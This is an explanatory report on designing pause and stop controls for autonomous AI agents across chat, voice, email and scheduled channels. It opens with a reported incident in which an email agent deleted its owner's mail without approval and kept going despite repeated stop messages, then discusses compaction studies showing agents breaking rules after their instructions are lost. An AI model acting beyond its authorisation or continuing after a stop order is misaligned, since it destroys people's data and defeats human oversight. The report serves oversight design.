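# Pause and stop controls for autonomous AI agents across communication channels

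## How an autonomous agent runs, and how one ignored its owner's stop messages

An autonomous AI agent pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as an email program or a command line, that act on other systems. People instruct it by chat, phone, email or a web page, and it can then work on its own for minutes or hours. Stop and pause controls let a person end or suspend that work. They are harder to build for an agent than for an ordinary program because an agent may receive orders through one channel while acting through several others, and an order to stop does not automatically reach actions already under way.

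A widely discussed example from February 2026 involves Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Yue had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and links to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Krebs on Security (2026) described OpenClaw as designed to take the initiative on its owner's behalf. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone.

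Yue had tried the setup for some weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and it had behaved well, so she gave the agent her real inbox. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a weblog, reproduced her X posts about what happened. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting anyway. Her screenshot of the chat shows her asking at 6:00 in the evening what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The commands the agent was running appear around her messages, one with the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote. She ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a later message in which she told the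 agent that it had not stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host".

TechBriefly (2026) put the loss at more than 200 emails, a figure that does not come from the posts Willison reproduced. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her mail. Her first post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), and speakers at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona debated it on the main stage.

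Yue said the agent lost her instruction because her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", a shortening of the conversation. She called the episode a rookie mistake. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to another user, who had suggested that other instructions might have pushed the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted every such line she could find and had perhaps missed one.

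Other people suggested why the stop failed. One reply on X said that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. PC Gamer noted that Yue had tried several variations but never the word alone, and also raised the possibility that the whole story was invented. All these accounts rely on one person's posts and screenshots, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as proof of a cause. Finding the cause requires examining how such a system works and looking at controlled experiments that recreate the situation.

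### The parts of an agent

When people speak of "the AI", they usually mean the language model, which on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, does everything else. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes what this program does, based on building one and testing ten others. The harness sends the model a request containing the instructions and the conversation so far. The model's reply may include a tool call, which is text that specifies a tool for the harness to run and the inputs to use. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. A step is one request and the tool runs that follow it. A turn is the series of steps between a message that starts work and the harness handing control back to the person.

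In Yue's case, a step would have gone roughly like this. The model wrote a command to search the inbox for up to twenty emails, the harness ran it on the Mac mini, and the list of emails came back as new text for the model to read. In a following step, the model wrote a command to trash some of them.

The model receives no information between requests, so a stop message typed on a phone can influence it only if the harness includes that message in a later request. But every tool call passes through the harness before it runs, so the harness can block a command whatever the model has written. Joshi therefore treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision".

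A channel is any route by which a person and an agent exchange messages or commands. Yue used two that evening. The chat app sent her messages to the harness, which could treat them as commands or as more conversation. The Mac mini gave her control of the operating system, so she could end the harness.

Some of an agent's work happens outside this loop. An agent can start a helper agent, which does part of the job with its own model requests and tool calls. It can also leave a process running in the background, for example when a command exceeds its time limit and the harness moves it there so that the conversation can continue. It can also have scheduled jobs, which start at a set time whether or not anyone is present. Willison (2026) counted these among the defining attractions of OpenClaw and its imitators. Ending the main loop does not by itself end any of them. Even a single tool call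 can do a lot of work. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. If the command was itself a loop, it could have kept trashing emails without any further output from the model.

### How an instruction disappears

A model can read only a limited amount of text in one request. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the standing instructions, tool descriptions and full message history, including every tool call and result, all count toward the limit. The emails an agent reads therefore use up space too. Once a request no longer fits, the model's provider rejects it and the work stalls.

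The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has a model summarize the older part of the conversation and replaces that part with the summary. OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction* describes this procedure and says that the most recent messages stay unchanged and the full history remains on disk. However, the harness no longer sends the older messages to the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model cannot access whatever a compaction discards for the rest of the session, and that the agent may then make decisions that contradict the original conversation.

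An instruction such as "wait for my approval" is particularly easy to lose in a summary. A summary written to keep a task moving records the goal, the progress and the next action, and it can seem complete without a condition on how to do the task. The summariser may not receive the full condition either. In OpenClaw's current design, the summariser's input is limited to 160,000 characters. The owner's older messages get a quarter of that, and each is cut to at most 2,000 characters. OpenClaw also checks the summary's quality, but if those checks keep failing, it stores the best summary it has, which may omit older details.

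Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt Yue's situation to see how often this happens. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it for suggestions, and added the condition "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary. The researchers then sent a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the condition.

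The condition survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 47 still passed without a deletion, so someone who tries such an agent a few times may well see nothing wrong. A small test inbox is even less informative. In a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries of short conversations, of about 10,000 tokens, kept up to roughly 90% of such conditions in one kind of task, and that the share fell as conversations grew. A small inbox may also never fill the context window, in which case weeks of good behaviour give no evidence about what happens after a compaction.

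*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models break rules because compaction deletes the rules or because a long conversation makes models attend less to old instructions. It used workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Across seven models, violations rose from 0% with the full conversation in view to 30% after compaction. One of the models, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted conversation. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. This is good evidence that the deletion causes the violations, at least for this model.

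Chen also found that the place of a rule matters. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness preserves. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule was given as a user instruction, and by 45 points when it was a memory entry. The memory result is relevant to Yue's incident, because the agent told her afterwards that it had written a new rule into its memory: show the plan, get approval, then act. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* described the contents of that memory file as effectively safe from compaction. That is true if the harness reloads the file after every summary, as Joshi recommends for standing rules. If the rule is only in the conversation as something the agent once read, Chen's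 result suggests that compaction can remove it like any other text.

### A written instruction and an enforced control

Even if the rule survives, the model still has to follow it, and the evidence on how reliably models do so is mixed. In Chen's main comparison, there were no violations when the rule was still in the summary. Wang and colleagues repeated the condition in the first message after compaction and still counted unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. One likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as lose the rule. In one session they describe in detail, the request to *suggest* deletions had become a plan to delete promotional and spam mail, so a repeated condition would have conflicted with a summary that presented deletion as the task.

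An enforced control, by contrast, sits in the harness or beyond it and works whether or not the rule is in the model's context. For instance, the harness can hold every deletion command until a person approves it by pressing a button, or the agent can lack a deletion tool altogether. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a read-only session in which OpenClaw withholds its own file-editing tools from the model and refuses to run commands. Even if the model loses every instruction it has received, it cannot use those tools to change a file. Enforced controls are less convenient, because somebody has to answer the approval requests and a read-only agent cannot tidy an inbox.

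OpenClaw can ask for approval before running commands, but its documentation says that an installation with a single trusted owner runs commands on the host without approval prompts unless the owner tightens the setting. OpenClaw calls this default an intentional choice about user experience. Yue's screenshot shows the agent running such commands. If her installation had kept the default, her sentence in the chat was the only protection her mail had from the model.

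The approval rule failed because it was text that compaction removed. Compaction does not explain why the stop failed, because it removes old messages and the owner's stop messages were new. A stop sent as a chat message works only if the harness delivers it while the work is still going on and something recognises it as an order to halt.

When a stop message reaches the model depends on the harness. Joshi describes some harnesses that hold a message until the current turn ends and others that add it to the running turn at the next step. In Joshi's own harness a turn can run to about 100 steps, so a message held for the next turn could arrive after the deletions are over. Even a message that arrives in time may not be recognized as a stop command. If the harness reacts only to certain words, as the reply to Yue suggested OpenClaw does, it may treat "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation.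 The model then decides how to respond, as it would with any other written instruction. It is not known which of these things happened to Yue's four messages.

Fixing one control would not have fixed the other. An enforced approval rule would have protected the emails that evening, but Yue would still have had no working stop on her phone the next time something went wrong. She would have lost fewer emails if the stop had worked, but only because she happened to be watching. The rule the agent later wrote into its memory covered only approval.

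Ending every process on the host did stop the deletions. This method is crude because it also ends unrelated work and leaves no orderly way to continue. It worked for Yue because she noticed the deletions within minutes, knew what to kill, and could get to the machine. An owner on a train, or an employee with no access to the host, would have had only the chat. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk. The case raises the questions of what a stop must do to work from every channel and what a person needs in order to use it.

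## What "pause", "stop" and "safe state" mean

Yue asked her agent for different things in different messages. "Do not do that", taken literally, forbids one action and leaves the agent free to try another. "Stop don't do anything" means the agent should stop all work. Anyone designing a stop button for an agent has to decide which of these the button means, and what happens to the running command, the commands due to follow it and the agent's access to the inbox.

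Five orders cover most of what a person may want, and this report uses working definitions for them because they are not taken from a standard. A pause suspends work and keeps its state so that an authorised person can resume it. A stop ends the agent's current work and prohibits any new action after it. Cancelling ends one task while the agent's other tasks continue. Rejecting refuses one action that the agent has proposed but not started. Redirecting changes a task while it runs.

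| Order | Current action | Later actions | Stored state | Permissions | Resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts at the next point where waiting does no harm | Wait | Harness keeps all of it | Agent keeps them but cannot use them | An authorised person resumes the same work |
| Stop | Ends, at once or after a short closing routine | None begin, including those of helper agents and scheduled jobs | Harness keeps a record of what happened | Agent loses them | Only through a new, deliberate start |
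| Cancel | Ends if it belongs to that task | Those of that task lapse, others go on | Harness keeps the record and may discard the plan | Unchanged for other tasks | The person has to give the task again |
| Reject | Never begins | Go on, and the agent may propose something else | Harness adds the refusal to it | Unchanged | Nothing to resume |
| Redirect | Usually runs to its end | Follow the new task | Still contains the old task | Unchanged unless someone alters them | Nothing to resume |

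Rejecting an action gives the least protection, because the agent keeps working. If a person rejects a command to delete emails, the agent may next propose a script that deletes them, and the person has to recognise this and reject it too. Redirecting the agent leaves the old task in the conversation alongside the new one. A later compaction may mix up the two tasks, and the agent may then return to the old one.

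A pause and a stop can look identical from outside, since the agent does nothing in either case, but they differ in what it takes to restart the agent. A paused agent still has its log-ins and its plan, so whoever lifts the pause restores everything in one step. A pause therefore suits an owner who wants ten minutes to read what the agent is about to do, but not one who suspects that an attacker is steering it.

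### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers faced the same questions earlier with machines that can crush people. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1 sorts machine stops into three categories. As defined by Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately, category 1 keeps the power on until the machine comes to a controlled halt and then removes it, and category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. The designer chooses among them by assessing the risks of each machine.

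Stopping a robot arm with the power on can be safer than cutting the power, even though cutting it stops the arm faster. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, when an arm loses power immediately, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. It could then hit something that the path was meant to avoid. In a category 1 stop, the power stays on and the arm follows its path until it stands still.

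Universal Robots gives its arms two controls that correspond closely to a stop and a pause. The red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop. A "safeguard stop", typically triggered by a light curtain or a scanner that detects a person nearby, is a category 2 stop, in which the arm stands still with its power on and can resume automatically or after a manual reset. Manufacturers differ on when a category 2 stop is suitable. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for any shutdown in danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

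None of this binds the maker of a software agent. EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Estonian edition of the standard, limits its scope to the electrical equipment of machines. The standard is still a useful analogy if it is clear what corresponds to power. The parts of a machine that lose power are the motors and cylinders that produce movement, and their counterparts in an agent are its tools. A model that keeps writing text after the harness has blocked every tool call is like a machine whose control panel is still lit but whose motors have no power.

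On this reading, a category 0 stop means ending the agent's processes or revoking its log-ins at once, which is roughly what Yue did at the Mac mini. In a category 1 stop, the harness accepts no new tool calls from the model, completes or undoes the action under way, records the result and then gives up the log-ins. A category 2 stop is a pause, because the harness halts at the same point but keeps the conversation and the log-ins.

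The closing routine of a controlled stop may need to take an extra step, such as checking with a bank whether a payment went through. This is compatible with the rule that no new action may begin, as long as the harness runs a prewritten routine and the model does not influence it. The extra step helps complete the stop, just as a machine may need power to brake.

The analogy with machines is inexact in several ways. A machine often has one power supply to cut, whereas an agent depends on a model, a harness and a separate log-in for each service. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or its access to tools. Either kind can leave work running. For example, if an agent has handed a job to another company's computer, ending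 every process on the agent's own computer does not stop that job.

Stopping a motor ends its movement, but an agent's effects remain after it stops. An effect is a change that an agent makes outside itself and cannot undo alone, such as sending an email. When a robot arm pauses, its workpiece stays where it was, but while an agent is paused overnight, log-ins may expire, prices may change and people may reply to its emails.

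The most dangerous difference between a motor and an agent is how long a controlled stop takes. Engineers can measure how long a motor takes to slow down, but a single tool call may last for hours. If one of the commands run on Yue's inbox was a loop, a stop that waited for the current action to finish would have let the whole loop finish. Cutting it off did less harm, because a half-emptied inbox is no more dangerous than an empty one. A controlled stop for an agent therefore needs a time limit, after which the harness ends the action whatever its state.

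### The rules for an emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out how an emergency stop must behave. A single human action triggers it, and it overrides all other functions in every operating mode. Until a person deliberately resets it, the stop stays in force and no start command works on the operations it halted. The reset must not restart the machine; it only allows someone to give a new start command.

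For an agent, the override rule means that a stop takes priority over every queued message and every instruction to finish the job no matter what. The reset rule means that lifting a stop must not release the tool calls that were waiting when the stop arrived. Some chat designs would break the reset rule. If the harness treats any new message as a signal to carry on, an owner who stops the agent and then asks "what did you just delete?" restarts the deletions.

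Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, explains that under ISO 13850 a person may reset an emergency stop only at the device that triggered it, and only after removing the hazard. The reason for requiring the same device is that whoever lifts the stop should first have looked at the danger. That reason applies to AI agents too, but the requirement itself suits them poorly, because an owner who stops an agent by phone may need a computer to see what it has done.

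An emergency stop's override must not impair other protective functions. ISO's examples are releasing trapped people and suppressing fires. Some equipment, such as a magnetic chuck gripping a workpiece, may have to keep running for the same reason. An agent's stop should likewise leave backups, activity logs and fraud alarms running.

The designer of an agent's stop control must also work out the consequences of a stop before any emergency, so that the person deciding whether to press the control need not consider them. Pressing it must halt the dangerous operations appropriately, without creating new hazards or requiring further action from anyone.

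ISO calls the reach of a machine's stop control its "span of control" and makes the whole machine the default. The designer may choose a narrower span if, for example, stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards, but must then make the boundaries clear to the person at the button. An agent's owner needs the same information, because a stop button in a chat window might stop only that conversation, or also the helper agents it started, or every agent on the account.

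*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, describes kill switches as ways to rapidly shut down processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. It separates surgical interventions, such as disconnecting one chip, from blunt ones, such as disconnecting a data centre, and suggests looking for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. This is sensible advice for officials who have time to find out where an incident comes from. ISO's broad default is better for someone watching their inbox disappear on a phone, who cannot make that comparison.

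### From the escalator to the agent

An escalator is about as easy to stop as a machine can be. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping it usually makes everyone safer. Perez uses it as the simplest of four types of interruption and shows that even this type fails. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. However, a needless emergency stop can make riders fall.

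Abruptly stopping a process plant can be dangerous. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction, and a sudden halt can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to avoid. Qualified operators and automatic protections therefore shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. In a common design, a loss of power or of a signal automatically moves the plant towards its safe state. Stopping a plant also requires more knowledge. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms reached the control room, but the staff misread them, and a toxic release killed four workers.

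On a railway, stopping one train also changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so their drivers have to be told. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who ran over a charge had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

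The passenger alarm on a modern British train shows that the right response to a stop request depends on circumstances. If the train is at a platform, the alarm applies the brakes. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Continuing can be the right decision but still frighten the people who pulled the alarm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers who saw no response to their alarm climbed out onto the track. A person who gives a stop order needs to know that it has been received, even when the correct response is to keep going for another minute.

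Perez places agents last because they combine these difficulties. Their work is spread across models, tools, cloud services and the people who use them. The developer, the deployer (the party that puts the agent to use) and the company that runs the computers can each halt only part of it. An agent may also act to defeat the stop, which neither a train nor a chemical reaction can do. Perez adds that the order is not a simple ranking: a railway is not necessarily harder to stop than a plant, but the difficulty arises at a different point.

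Some agents are easy to stop. An agent that only edits files on a single computer is close to the escalator, since whoever sits at the computer can stop it and an abrupt stop does little harm. If the same agent can also make payments, stopping it raises the same problem as stopping the process plant. If it can start helper agents on other computers, it raises the same problem as the railway. What makes an agent hard to stop, and the condition in which the stop should leave things, both depend on what the agent is doing when the order arrives.

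### Safe state in four cases

A safe state is a condition in which the halted system, and whatever it was acting on, can be left without causing further harm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also uses the phrase. The second half of the definition is easily forgotten, and Perez recounts a disaster that resulted. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes were too few to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running engine to supply them. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, but nobody made sure that the stopped train would stay in place. With no engine running, the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and 47 people died.

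Halting immediately can also be clearly wrong. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". The right choice is rarely so obvious for software agents. The following four hypothetical cases each involve a choice between an immediate halt, a controlled halt and a handover to a person.

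Halting an agent immediately is harmless if it has not yet submitted a bank transfer, because no money moves. After submission, the bank may still process the payment, but the halted agent cannot receive the result. Nobody then knows whether the money has gone, and a restarted agent might pay twice. A controlled halt does less harm at this point. The harness blocks all further payments, checks the status of this one with the bank, records the result and then shuts off access. If the payment was fraudulent or went to the wrong account, a person has to take over and ask the bank to recall it. The safe state is one in which every payment is either unsent or has a known outcome.

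A database migration moves records from an old arrangement to a new one, often while other programs are using them. If the database treats the whole migration as a single transaction, it will undo an unfinished one by itself, so an immediate halt is safe. Large migrations often run in batches instead, and cutting one off may leave half the customers in the old tables and half in the new. A shop's website that reads only one set of tables would then miss the other half. In this case, the harness should finish the current batch and halt at a point from which the engineers know they can either continue or go back. If the reason for the stop is that the migration is corrupting records, however, every further batch adds damage, and the least harmful course is to halt it immediately, block other programs from writing to the database and call an engineer.

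On a phone call with a distressed caller, an immediate halt cuts the agent's voice off mid-sentence. A controlled halt that ends with a polite goodbye is hardly better, because the caller still loses the only contact they had. The least harmful course is for the agent to hand the call over to a trained person, keeping the line open and doing nothing else until that person has started speaking. If the agent's own words are the danger, the harness should silence the model at once and play a recorded message while it transfers the call. A service that cannot guarantee that a trained person will answer needs a backup, such as a direct transfer to a crisis line, before it takes its first call.

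Halting an agent that controls a building's heating leaves the boiler and valves at their last settings. In January, this may freeze the pipes and endanger frail residents if the boiler was off, or overheat the rooms if it was on full. A person is a poor substitute for the agent overnight, since nobody will sit at the controls adjusting them. The building needs an ordinary thermostat that works without the agent and takes over when the agent stops sending commands. An immediate halt then does the least harm. If there is no such thermostat, the harness has to move the heating to a moderate setting first and then call someone to watch it, which is a controlled halt followed by a handover.

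The least harmful kind of stop differs among the four cases, and in two of them it changes while the action is in progress. The person ordering the stop cannot be relied on to work out which kind to use, and ISO's rule about the emergency button reflects this. The model should not decide either, because its judgement may be the reason for the stop. The designer therefore has to specify the safe state for each action in advance. For every tool, the harness needs a record of whether it may cut the action off or must complete or undo it, how long that may take, and who or what takes over afterwards. It also needs a fallback in case the planned ending fails, for example because the bank does not reply or the engineer is asleep.

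Such a list is practical for an agent with a dozen narrow tools. It is much harder to write for an agent with a general command line, because the agent can then do almost anything the computer's owner can, and the designer cannot write a safe ending for a command nobody has thought of yet. One remedy is to use the command line only for work that can be cut off at any moment, such as editing copies of files, and to route payments, database changes and phone calls through separate tools with known endings. This makes the agent less flexible, but without it, operators would find out what an abrupt halt does to a payment or a patient only when somebody stops the agent.

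## Getting a stop from any channel to the agent

A planned ending for every tool helps only if a stop message reaches the harness. The message passes through seven steps between the person and the work, and it can fail at any of them.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The person gives the order on some channel | The phone has no signal |
| Received | The harness gets the message from the channel | A mail server delivers it ten minutes late |
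| Recognised | The harness identifies it as a command | The harness takes it for conversation |
| Moved ahead | The stop overtakes the messages already waiting | It waits its turn until the work is over |
| Recorded | The harness writes the stop where every part of the agent will look | One conversation stops while a helper agent elsewhere carries on |
| Enforced | The harness checks the record before each action | It checks too rarely, and an action slips through |
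| Confirmed | The person learns on every channel that the work has halted | The person takes "message delivered" to mean "stopped" |

The record in the fifth step is the shared run state, which is stored once for all channels and shows whether the agent may act. Without it, each channel needs its own stop, and anyone who needs to stop the agent quickly has to know which channel its work depends on.

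### The phrases OpenClaw recognises

OpenClaw users can stop a run with the command /stop or with an ordinary phrase. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists twenty such phrases in English, including "stop", "halt", "please stop" and "stop the agent", and mentions common equivalents in eight other languages. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my emails" doesn't end the run and goes to the model like any other message.

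Until late February 2026, the list had only six words, as OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The harness trimmed the message, converted it to lower case and looked for an exact match, so it recognized "STOP" but not "stop!". One of the project's automated tests checked that the harness ignored "stop please".

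None of Yue's three orders, as Willison reproduced them, was on the old list. The change added "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw", and made the harness disregard punctuation at the end of a message. It left out her first order, "do not do that", and included a test that required the harness to ignore that phrase. The maintainers reversed this in version 2026.2.24, whose notes list the exact phrase "do not do that" as a stop trigger (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's release feed (2026) dates that version to 25 February, two days after Yue's post.

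Neither OpenClaw document mentions Yue, and her posts do not give the version she was running. If she was running any earlier version, none of her orders would have triggered the abort, and the harness would have passed all three on as conversation. This is the best available explanation for the failed stop, but it is an inference from the code, since nobody has published her machine's logs.

The harness can apply a fixed list of stop phrases without calling the model, and developers can test each phrase. But frightened people tend to write full sentences, and the list only helps someone who writes one of its phrases.

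### When a stop arrives as conversation

Suppose the owner writes "please stop deleting my emails" in the middle of a run. If OpenClaw does not recognise the message as a command, what happens to it depends on a setting. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four modes for messages that arrive while the agent is working.

| Mode | What OpenClaw does with the message | When the deletions can end |
|---|---|---|
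| Steer (the default) | Adds it to the running work before the next model request | After the current tool calls, if the model complies |
| Followup | Holds it, then starts a new turn with it | When the run ends by itself |
| Collect | Holds it and merges it with other waiting messages where it can | When the run ends by itself |
| Interrupt | Aborts the run and starts a new one with the message | When the abort takes effect |

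OpenClaw made steering the default only in April 2026, so the table does not show what became of Yue's messages in February.

Steering gives the message a fair chance of reaching the model in time, but ordinary steering does not interrupt a running tool. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the tool finishes first, even if it takes longer than two minutes. A looping delete command would therefore run to its end before the model received the message. If the model has requested several tool calls in sequence, the first always runs. OpenClaw then checks for new messages before each later call and skips the remaining calls if it finds one. If the model has requested several calls in parallel, OpenClaw starts them together and delivers the message after all of them have ended.

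OpenClaw's own web interface has a partial remedy, a "Send now" link that interrupts certain running tools so that the model reads the message sooner. The model still decides how to respond. OpenClaw warns that an ordinary-language request to stop, whether steered or queued, "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

The queue can also lose a plain-language stop. By default, it holds twenty messages per conversation. When it is full, OpenClaw drops the oldest messages and keeps a short summary of them, though another setting makes it refuse the newest message instead. In a busy group chat, a request to stop could reach the model only as part of a summary, or not at all.

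Owners can also set the mode separately for each channel. OpenClaw's sample configuration uses steer by default, collect on Discord and followup on X. With those settings, a message that would redirect a running agent on WhatsApp would wait until the end of the run on Discord, so an owner couldn't rely on what they had learned in one app when using the other.

In interrupt mode, any new message ends the run, so a stop request works however it is worded. But messages like "thanks" and "also check the spam folder" end it too. The mode also conflicts with ISO's reset rule, since a single message both stops the old run and starts a new one.

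### What a recognised stop reaches

OpenClaw handles a recognised stop without passing it to the model. It aborts the current run, clears the messages waiting in that conversation and stops the helper agents that the conversation started. Its reply gives the number of helpers stopped.

OpenClaw cancels the waiting messages before it ends the active run. If it ended the active run first, the queue could start the next waiting message before the stop was complete. Under the current design, one "stop" should end all the tasks, although PC Gamer quoted advice on X to say it several times if several tasks were queued.

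When someone stops the agent, OpenClaw selects the messages to cancel at a single moment. Any message it accepts after that moment remains valid and runs once the stopped work has settled, so if a colleague writes to the agent a second after the stop, the agent starts working again. OpenClaw's stop is therefore closer to cancelling the current work than to keeping the agent stopped. After a planned restart of its own program, OpenClaw resumes interrupted work, but not work that somebody stopped.

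Stopping a background process requires a separate command. OpenClaw instructs owners to ask the agent to run a "kill" action with the process's identifier. An owner in a hurry may not know the identifier, and the request goes through the model, which may be the part that is misbehaving. Interrupting an agent that is waiting for a background command ends the wait, but the command keeps running. Scheduled jobs have their own queues so that they can run alongside conversations, and stopping a conversation may not stop them.

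### Buttons, voices and inboxes

A stop button avoids the problem of wording. Slack, the workplace chat service, shows one while an agent's session has the status "processing". According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, clicking the button sends the agent's developer a notice, called an event, naming the channel, thread and person. The developer's app then has to stop the work, clean up, confirm the stop to the person and change the session's status.

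Slack itself only cuts off any text the agent was streaming into the thread. The agent's tools can still be running, so the person may wrongly think the agent has stopped. The status is better evidence because it stays at "processing" until the app changes it, but only if the developer has the app change it after the work ends rather than as soon as the event arrives. If the app has not subscribed to the event, Slack shows a loading indicator that users can't click.

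The event also applies to only one thread. If someone in that thread asked the agent to email forty clients, the app has to work out that the emails belong to that thread. For controls that last longer than one exchange, Slack's *Governance and trust* recommends the App Home, the app's own page in Slack, where a person can see all running work and pause or stop it without searching for the thread where it began.

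On a phone call, the difficulty is telling an interruption from the "uh-huh" or "ok" that listeners say while the other person is talking, to show that they are following. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents that negotiate freight prices. Two used the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, which chain speech recognition, a language model and a speech synthesiser. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that listens and speaks directly. A program played the same recordings of a haulier to each agent.

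With default settings, the Pipecat and LiveKit agents stopped talking at almost every murmur and often treated it as an answer. After the recorded haulier said "ok" over the agent's voice, the Pipecat agent registered a deal in three of its 15 calls, the LiveKit agent in two of 15, and the GPT-Live agent in none of 15. These counts come from one speaker and are too small to rank the products. But in those five calls the agent fell silent and then registered a deal, so silence on the line is poor evidence that an agent has stopped.

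A voice agent therefore needs different rules for its speech and for its work. It can stop speaking at any sound, since it can easily start again, but it should halt its work only on a recognised phrase or a key press. The check for the phrase should not wait for the model, because the median wait for a substantive answer in the experiment was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, and calling a tool added about another second. Speech recognition got between 1.5% and 6% of words wrong in these clean recordings, and a real phone line is noisier. A key such as 9 lets the caller stop the agent without relying on speech recognition.

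Email is a slow way to stop an agent because mail servers may hold a message and retry later, and many programs check for new mail only every few minutes. An emailed "Stop" also usually includes a signature and a copy of the earlier message, so software that requires the command to be the whole text must remove these first. A stop link in every email the agent sends its owner is quicker. The link should open a page with a stop button rather than trigger the stop itself, because security scanners open links in emails to check them.

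Some work happens outside any conversation, such as scheduled jobs and tasks started by a webhook, an automatic message that one program sends to another when, for instance, a customer fills in a form. GoClaw, another agent program, has a "panic stop" that checks every incoming message for a stop phrase before doing anything else and, if it finds one, cancels all of the user's sessions. According to GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, this works from the web, Telegram, WhatsApp and a terminal, but not through webhooks or scheduled jobs. The limit is sensible because otherwise a stranger could halt the agent by typing "STOP" in a form, but the owner still needs another way to stop work that a form starts.

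A job that has not started yet is especially easy to overlook. The freight system behind Popoca Moran and colleagues' experiment negotiates over WhatsApp first and has a voice agent call the haulier if there is no agreement after thirty minutes. Someone who stops the negotiation in the twenty-ninth minute presumably does not want the phone call either, so the stop has to cancel that too.

### Pauses that cover only some channels

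Products differ in how far a pause reaches, and the button's label does not always show this. Companies use SleekFlow to answer customers on WhatsApp and other channels. Yip, in *Manage AI agent sessions in Inbox with Human-AI Conversation Control*, explains that when an employee replies to a customer manually, the agent automatically pauses for that customer. If the company has set up the agent on several channels together, a reply on one pauses it on all of them, as a person would expect.

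Scheduled messages, broadcasts and messages sent through another program are exceptions and do not pause the agent. If an employee answers from the company's own customer database, connected to SleekFlow by software, the agent would stay active and the customer might get two different answers. Ending a session also does not stop the agent from enrolling the same customer again later, unless somebody changes its enrolment settings.

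Pinecall, a toolkit for building phone and messaging agents, lets developers pause an agent for one conversation, for one contact or entirely. It recommends the last option to "turn off the AI completely", but its table of supported channels lists pausing as available only on WhatsApp and planned for voice and web chat. A developer who missed the table could pause the entire agent and find it still answering the phone.

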